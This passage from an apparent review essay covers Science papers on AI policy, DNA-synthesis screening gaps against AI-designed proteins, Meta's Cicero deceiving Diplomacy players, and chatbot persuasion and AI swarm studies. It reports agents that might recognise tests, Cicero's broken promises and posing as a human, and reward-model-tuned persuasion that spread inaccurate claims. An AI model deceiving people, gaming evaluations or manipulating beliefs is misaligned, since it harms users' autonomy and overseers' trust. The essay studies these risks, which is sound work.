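Much of this overlaps with the 2024 paper on extreme risks, and Bommasani and his co-authors thank Bengio in their acknowledgements. Both groups favor outside testing, incident reporting and if-then rules. Bommasani's group thinks people who disagree about when evidence of danger will appear can use such rules to agree now on what to do if it does.

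The two groups differ over what governments may require before the evidence is strong. The 2025 authors would require companies to disclose information, but they recommend only incentives for testing and propose no licences or halts. Bengio and colleagues would require safety cases, and Cohen and colleagues would ban some agents outright. The 2025 authors also warn against relying only on the computing power used in training to decide which companies must comply, whereas Cohen's ban needs some such limit.

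Which approach is better depends on how the danger would appear. If AI causes more and more scams, break-ins and small accidents, good monitoring will detect the trend and governments can tighten the rules. But if Cohen is right that capable agents will recognize when they are being tested, more testing would only give false reassurance. Evidence-first policy is a sensible way to handle most of the harms on the international report's list, but it offers no good way to handle such agents.

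Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had argued in February 2025 that evidence-based AI policy must start with rules that help people find and study the risks. The Science authors cited them and mostly agreed. Some of the Science authors declared ties to AI companies. Sanjeev Arora worked part-time at Meta, and Ion Stoica was executive chairman of the data company Databricks. These ties may matter to readers who remember the tobacco example, although the paper's proposals would require big AI companies to disclose more than they do now.

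The paper's closest link to a law is indirect, through a report for California's governor. Three of the paper's authors, Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, led the working group that published the report in June 2025, and Bommasani was one of the report's writers. The group recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation and reporting of incidents. In September the governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The report came out six weeks before the Science paper, so the paper mainly gave a wider audience to ideas already on their way into law.

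### Two proposals for biosecurity

DNA synthesis screening is a defence outside the AI system, and Science has published proposals about it and a test of it. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Most of these companies check what a customer has ordered, and often who the customer is, to catch requests for dangerous sequences. An AI system can help someone design a harmful protein, but the protein can't hurt anyone until someone makes it, so the DNA order is a good place for a check.

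In a January 2024 editorial, *Protein design meets biosecurity*, the biologists David Baker of the University of Washington and George Church of Harvard proposed strengthening that check (Baker and Church, 2024). They wanted DNA makers everywhere to screen every sequence they produce and also keep a record of it, since screening alone might miss new proteins that may not resemble any known threat. Investigators would search the records only in an emergency, under rules set in advance, and encryption would protect trade secrets.

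A record can't stop the first attack, but Baker and Church argued that biology is too complicated for anyone to make a dangerous agent at the first attempt, so investigators could trace early failures. They added that knowing records exist might deter people. Record-keeping works only if nearly every DNA maker takes part, including the owners of small laboratory machines that make DNA. Baker and Church also feared that strict AI rules would slow protein design, Baker's own field.

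In *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance*, a Policy Forum of 23 August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued that DNA screening was necessary but not enough. They pointed out that no country required it by law, and a new White House directive covered only buyers with federal funding. They wanted a US agency to have independent experts evaluate a narrow class of biological AI models before release, regardless of who funded the models, and to impose safety measures if needed.

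The class included models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large amounts of computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations. Probably no biological model had come close to that figure. It also included models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread. Evaluators would use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and decide in advance what result would count as a warning. Officials would favour openness by default.

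Bloomfield and colleagues were particularly concerned about open weights. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, had tried to prevent misuse by leaving certain viruses out of its training data, and then published its weights. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were harmless, but the episode showed that a developer's precautions may do little to prevent misuse after release. Three of the paper's ten authors had helped to create Evo.

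Bloomfield and colleagues expected such an evaluation to show that the models of 2024 did not pose a substantial risk. They still wanted evaluation to be compulsory, because the data and computing power for more dangerous models might already exist. So they would act on weaker evidence than Bommasani's group would, but their proposal covers far fewer models than that of Bengio's group.

### What the screening study found

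While these proposals were appearing, a Microsoft team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz was secretly testing DNA screening software. Horvitz is the executive who co-wrote the June 2026 editorial on control. In late 2023, while preparing for a workshop, the two had found that the software could miss some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They told a few officials and DNA companies but otherwise kept the finding confidential, as security researchers do with a software flaw.

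In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported the work in a research article, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Detection improved greatly after developers updated their screening software, which then caught almost all of the potentially hazardous designs but still missed some.

Jon Arizti Sanz, a biosecurity researcher at the Broad Institute who was not involved in the work, called the paper one of the first to offer "really clear evidence" of the problem, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). But the team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

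The study gives some support to both sides of the policy debate. It shows that people can test a defence outside the AI system and repair it without restricting the AI tools. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that safeguards should come more "at the systems level and less at the model level", because a tool that is good at designing useful proteins is also good at designing bad ones. But the defence had a serious gap that its makers had not noticed, which is a reason not to rely on it alone. Wittmann agreed that screening should be one of several lines of defence.

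The repair may not last. In a July follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the updated software a harder test and found that it mostly held up, although two of the four tools needed newer versions. They expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and its possible successors are not ready for use. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, a co-author of both papers, said on the podcast that he would like to see such a study every six months.

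### Who may see the data

According to Wittmann, the main screening providers had a fix within a week or two, and the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish. Some of the experts it consulted opposed ever sharing such information, while others said people needed it to build defences.

Tessa Alexanian, a co-author from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, said the team decided what to publish by asking, for each kind of data, whether releasing it would make harm any easier than it already was. This is the marginal-risk question again, and here it led them to include a lot of information in the Science paper that they had left out of their December 2024 preprint.

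The researchers still withheld some sensitive details. The Tech reports that Science rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. In Horvitz's milder account, the reviewers asked for the missing details.

The solution was managed access through a third party. IBBIS holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by how dangerous they might be. Researchers who want access must give their name, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts considers each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. Alexanian said most people with a good reason should get access, and anyone IBBIS turns down will receive the reasons and can respond. Under the terms, data that is no longer dangerous can be released, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for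 an endowment to keep the scheme running.

In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz wrote that, as far as the team knew, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such a scheme before. Science had faced the problem in 2011, when a US advisory board asked it and Nature to leave out details of bird flu experiments. After months of argument, both journals published the studies in full.

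The main argument for managed access is that it lets other scientists check the work and build better screening without a public release of the most sensitive material. A permanent scheme also works better than private requests to authors, who may change jobs or stop answering email.

The arrangement has weaknesses, though. Most readers must trust results they can't examine. Researchers without a recognised institution may find it harder to qualify, and if someone breaks a signed promise and leaks the data, it can't be retrieved. IBBIS is also not a fully independent gatekeeper, since Alexanian works there and Microsoft, the lead author's employer, funds the scheme. Baker and Church had urged publishers to discourage scientists from using biosecurity "as an excuse to not share new methods". A formal procedure with written reasons for refusal partly meets that concern, and for this study it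 was probably better than publishing everything or nothing.

The July 2026 follow-up used the same arrangement, with IBBIS holding the data, but it came from largely the same team and appeared in a different journal. Similar ideas have spread further in work on AI tools and pathogen data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposed tiers of access to the tools. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, plans stricter identity checks for people who use the riskier parts of its pandemic-preparedness system.

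In February 2026, Science published the broadest version, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, in which Bloomfield and a new group of co-authors proposed that governments and funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that could make AI models dangerous, and regularly review the restrictions. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praised the proposal but questioned how it would have worked early in the pandemic. In January 2020, Chinese scientists put the genome of the new virus online for anyone to use, and vaccine developers started work within days. A committee that took even two weeks to review each request would have delayed them, so any such scheme needs a fast exception for emergencies.

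## Experiments on deception and political persuasion

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that an advanced AI system might win people's trust and use it against them. Science has published several relevant experiments on how AI systems negotiate with people or change their minds.

### Cicero and its promises

The earliest of these papers, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, came out online on 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT. It describes Cicero, an AI system from Meta that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs and can make promises they don't have to keep. Then they all move at once.

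Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built Cicero from a language model, which wrote the messages, and a planner, which chose the moves. They trained the language model on text from the internet and then on almost 13 million messages from online games. The planner predicted each player's strategy by assuming that the player would maximise

*u*(π) − λ*D*(π, τ)

Here π is the strategy, *u*(π) is the player's expected payoff from it, and *D*(π, τ) measures how far it departs from τ, an estimate of how people would usually play in that position after that conversation. The planner predicts typical human play when λ is large, and predicts that players will do whatever benefits them most when it is small.

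An "intent" connected the two parts, a pair of planned moves, one for Cicero and one for the player it was writing to. The team had labelled the training messages with the moves they implied, so the language model learned to write messages that fitted a given plan. For example, if Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with another player's help, the model might ask that player for support there. Filters then removed many of the messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim.

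Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The researchers did not tell players that a machine was in their game until the study was over. Only one player voiced a suspicion, though the five-minute negotiation rounds left little time to notice odd messages.

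Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Its messages about the current turn reflected the move it planned at that moment, and experts judged 93% of a sample of messages consistent with its plan even before filtering. The team acknowledged that Cicero occasionally contradicted its plans.

In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) examined the game records and disagreed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts one game in which Cicero, playing France, promised to support England while arranging with Germany to attack it. Park and colleagues called this premeditated deception. They also found broken agreements and a message in which Cicero posed as a person with a girlfriend. They concluded that AI systems can learn to deceive even when their developers try to make them honest.

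Cicero's design helps explain how both sides could find support for their view. Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, and then played the latest version. When it chose a move, it gave little weight to consistency with what it had said. Its statements about later turns drew on a model that imitated human players, so it might promise something for next year without having planned to do it. "Largely honest" therefore describes Cicero's messages about the current turn better than its dealings with a player over a whole game. It is harder to say whether the deception was "premeditated", because Cicero didn't model how its messages would affect a relationship in the long run, but it did discard messages that would have lost it an advantage.

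Cicero is weaker evidence that AI can persuade people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that it wins most games but found that people were still better at communication and persuasion. Much of Cicero's success probably came from good planning.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported two experiments with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group had a conversation about something unrelated.

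The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average. On the scale from 0 to 100, a person who began at 80 would typically end near 64, still leaning towards believing the theory. The effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In June 2026 Science attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had told the journal they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The authors reported that corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. In September they posted corrected data, in which the main analyses included 2,044 people and belief still fell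 by about 20%.

The authors did that reanalysis themselves, so independent work matters more. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. He also thought journals should rerun authors' code on their data before accepting a paper.

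In other experiments, the effect held when people thought the chatbot was human (*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) and when the theories were antisemitic (*Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*). Uko (2026) reported in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that researchers have since shown that chatbots can also counter theories that are still emerging.

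The same skill can spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. Among 3,996 Americans, the chatbots arguing against the theory were not consistently more persuasive, and participants rated those promoting it as more informative. But a later correction could reverse the increase in belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

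### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Science published a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, on 4 December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. David Rand, a co-author of the conspiracy study, was one of the senior authors, and several of the others worked at the UK AI Security Institute.

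Participants rated their agreement with statements about one issue from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups' final averages, so it is nine points if the first group ends at 59 and the control group at 50. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could stop after two turns and still get paid.

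A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. Lisa Argyle, whose smaller study had found no advantage for conversation, discussed the results in a Perspective in Science, according to Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*.

The team then measured what made some chatbots more persuasive than others:

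| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training (projected from a trend) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, on open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, on developers' finished models | 0.63 | 9.8 |

The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts which replies will change people's minds. This is a form of post-training, meaning further training or adaptation after a model's first general stage. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method made a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a big company's safeguards.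 Training models to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that post-training matters more than model size, and that it raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. On developers' finished models, however, their reward model increased persuasiveness by only about 6%, little more than personalisation did. Their argument about the most advanced models depends heavily on comparing two versions of GPT-4o, which they assumed were the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed.

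Personalisation had less effect than many people fear. The models received a person's opinion and reasons, and in some tests also details such as age, education and party. No method of personalisation added more than one point. A company with years of someone's private chats might do better, but the experiments didn't test this.

The most effective of eight instructions told the chatbot to present plenty of facts and evidence. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. In the July 2025 preprint of the paper, each additional checkable claim was associated with an estimated 0.3 more points of persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, so the claims may not explain the whole difference.

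Many of those claims were wrong. The team used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 of them, and on a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. But when researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of settings moved opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims they produced were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

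The chatbots don't seem to have persuaded people through falsehoods. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Errors may just accumulate when a chatbot makes many claims. Developers might then be able to make chatbots more accurate without making them much less persuasive, at least where there is good evidence for the position they defend.

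### From survey answers to votes

The experiments give strong evidence that these conversations caused people to change their answers. Researchers assigned participants to groups at random, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, so participants weren't only trying to please the chatbot in the moment.

A nine-point average shift in answers doesn't show how many people switched sides or whether an election result would change, and nobody measured whether participants voted differently. In a campaign, people also hear from opponents, friends and the news. Views about well-known candidates may be harder to change. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that, in a companion study in Nature, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

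The biggest unknown is how many voters would have such a conversation. If a campaign got 5% of voters to talk to its chatbot and their opinions moved by nine points, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.45 points. If 40% of the effect remained a month later, the shift would then be less than 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that people would sustain demanding political discussions outside a survey.

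*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, skilled persuaders and elite debaters, a group that included four world champions. The paper notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange messages with voters. A campaign that now pays people to text voters might gain from switching to AI, even if each conversation has a modest effect.

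### Swarms of AI accounts

In January 2026 Science published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a Policy Forum that argues for policy rather than reporting new research. In it, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned of large groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with little human help, and adapt to how people respond. The 22 authors include Rand and Christopher Summerfield, the persuasion study's senior authors.

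Some steps in their argument rest on measurements. Language models can write falsehoods that readers rate as more human than those written by people, and chatbots have changed firmly held beliefs in experiments. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of rarely visited websites, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. This is evidence of an attempt to influence AI models, but it doesn't show how well the attempt works.

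Schroeder and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human staff limited the operation's speed and scale, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show that a faster operation would succeed.

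The rest is mostly prediction. The authors expect that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of variations of a message, and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. Swarms might also harass critics until they withdraw from public life, or weaken trust in elections enough for people to accept emergency rule. The authors call these pathways "conditional claims" and say that platform design, public scepticism and a return to trusted news outlets could reduce the harm.

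The persuasion experiments offer only limited support for these forecasts. They tested long private conversations full of claims, whereas a swarm would rely heavily on the impression that many people agree. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed some chatbots to tell people that others shared a view, and this worked less well than giving evidence. Seeing hundreds of apparently independent accounts agree may be more convincing than hearing one chatbot say that others agree, but that needs its own experiment. To establish how much risk swarms add, researchers would also have to compare them with existing human-run networks.

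Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor traffic continuously for suspicious coordination, with public audits, and to offer users optional "AI shields" that label or hide likely swarm posts. Platforms that refuse could lose access to advertising markets or app stores. These measures are meant to detect coordinated fake accounts, so nobody has to decide which political claims are true, and they could also catch networks run by people. The main danger is that a detector mistakes a real protest movement for a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues admit that the two are hard to tell apart, and that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms it dislikes.
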